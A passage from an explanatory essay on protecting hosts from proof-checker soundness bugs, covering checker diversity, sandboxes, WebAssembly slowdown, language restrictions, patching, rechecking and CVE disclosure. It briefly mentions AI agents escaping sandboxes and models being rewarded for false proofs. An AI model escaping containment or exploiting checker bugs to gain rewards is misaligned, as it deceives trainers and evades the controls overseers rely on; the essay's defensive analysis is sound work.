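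A checker that works differently should help more than another one with the same design. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the post that announced the bet on false proofs, suggests translating proofs into a simpler theory and checking them with a verified kernel for that theory. It also expresses the hope that a large variety of kernels could make it impractical to exploit them all at once. By the arithmetic above, the differences between the kernels matter more for this than their number.

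### Protection after acceptance

If every checker has failed, the host can still limit what the accepted code does. The protections differ in what they catch:

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time casts | use of a value as the wrong type | crashes when a cast fails |
| WebAssembly sandbox | access to memory or functions that the host has not provided | errors inside the program's own memory, misuse of what the host has provided |
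| Separate process with hardware memory protection | access to another program's memory | anything the operating system lets the process do, and bugs in the operating system |

Java's casts, which stop Amin and Tate's programs, cost a type test wherever the compiler has inserted one. Rust has no equivalent for lifetimes.

A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can access anything outside it only through functions the host supplies. If the Rust compiler wrongly accepted a reference to freed memory, the program could still corrupt its own data, but it could not read the host's.

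The arena gives a rough measure of how much WebAssembly slows a checker. It lists two Lean checkers, kefir and pestka, both as ordinary machine code and as what seems to be the same program in WebAssembly. On Mathlib, kefir's time rises from 5.68 to 7.62 minutes, about a third longer, and pestka's rises from 4.15 to 19.2 minutes, more than four and a half times as long. On a much smaller file, kefir takes about seven times as long in WebAssembly, probably because of a fixed start-up time. The slowdown therefore varies too much between checkers and files for a single figure to be of much use to a host.

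A separate process relies on the processor's memory protection. The operating system decides which regions of memory each process may use, and the processor blocks access to the rest. Ordinary machines already make these checks on every memory access, so most of the overhead comes from starting processes and passing data between them. A program that exchanges small messages with its host millions of times a second will slow down much more than one that receives a file and returns an answer.

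None of this helps with eBPF as Linux uses it, because an eBPF program runs inside the operating-system kernel rather than in a separate process.

Sandboxes should be treated with as much suspicion as checkers. Comparator's sandbox lets untrusted code write to `/dev`, the directory through which Linux programs reach hardware and other system services, and Böving said this worried him. He designed comparator to split its work between processes with as few permissions as possible, so that one mistake would not expose everything. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* cites recent breaches in which AI agents escaped sandboxes, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face, as a reason to expect more. It suggests running comparator's untrusted code in a verified sandbox.

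A host with more at risk can use two machines. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Niels Voss suggested building a proof on an ordinary "work" computer and checking it on a trusted one. The trusted machine would never run the author's code. It would still have to parse the author's data, but that is a much smaller task to get right.

Sandboxes protect a host from hostile code, but they do little about a false theorem, which can cause harm without any code running if people believe it. If a company installs a program because of a false proof that it is safe, a sandbox around the proof checker doesn't help, though one around the program might.

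### Accepting a smaller language

A host can also refuse the features that checkers most often get wrong. It could ban the wildcards behind Amin and Tate's examples in Java, or unsafe blocks and build scripts in Rust. Comparator similarly restricts proofs to a list of permitted axioms. In response to Hanson's exploit, SafeVerify's developer made the tool reject definitions marked as unsafe before it replays a proof.

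Lean's developers have restricted what the proof kernel accepts. They say it now rejects certain irregular inductive types that could previously appear in places it did not fully examine. It also now limits the size of numbers to 128 megabytes by default, though users who need larger ones can raise the limit.

More severe restrictions quickly leave valid proofs unchecked. Breitner's mini kernel, which handles only part of Lean, accepts none of the arena's invalid proofs, but it returns no verdict on 45 of the 150 valid tests, including Mathlib. A host that used it alone could not use most of the existing library.

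Restricting a language forces human programmers to rewrite working code. An AI system can rewrite its own code with little effort, so a host could reasonably impose stricter limits on it than on a person. The host could reject any program that uses a doubtful feature and have the model try again. Rejecting a safe program, a failure of completeness, would then use some extra computing time, while each banned feature would remove one place where a soundness hole could occur. This works best for new code, since older libraries may depend on the banned features.

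### Patches, rechecking and disclosure

Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug within an hour of the report, and SafeVerify's developer closed the hole Hanson found within six hours of his post. By comparison, the Rust compiler's issue 25860 has been open since 2015.

Even a quick fix protects a host only after the host installs it, and it doesn't correct answers the faulty checker has already given. To recheck those answers, the host has to run the corrected checker on its old certificates. It therefore needs to have kept the exported proof, the trusted statement, and the list of axioms it allowed, not just a record that Lean accepted the proof.

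Rechecking proofs takes little compute, but a repaired checker may be stricter than the old one and reject valid proofs. A proof that fails after an update might use an inductive type that the new version forbids, or a number above the new limit. Somebody has to find out why it failed before calling the theorem false.

Some consequences are harder to reverse. Rejecting a program after the host has run it won't retrieve the data it read. If a trainer rewarded a model for a false proof, the reward has already changed the model, and the trainer would have to return to an earlier copy or train the behavior out. This is a good reason to run a second checker before giving a reward.

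Hosts also need to know about bugs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls for soundness bugs in proof assistants to receive CVE numbers, like vulnerabilities in other software, and for the projects to have enough money to investigate reports. A Rocq bug appeared in the OSV database in August 2026, which suggests that the practice has begun. Once a bug has a CVE number, automatic tools can warn a company that one of its machines has a faulty checker, even if nobody there reads Lean's release notes.

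A CVE number won't tell a host how much a bug matters to it, since that depends on whose proofs the host checks.

Public reports, including the arena's test proofs, also help attackers exploit hosts that haven't updated. Secrecy would protect those hosts for a while but leave other checkers with the same fault unrepaired. Nanoda had the faulty test for propositions too, and the Lean Language Reference advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.
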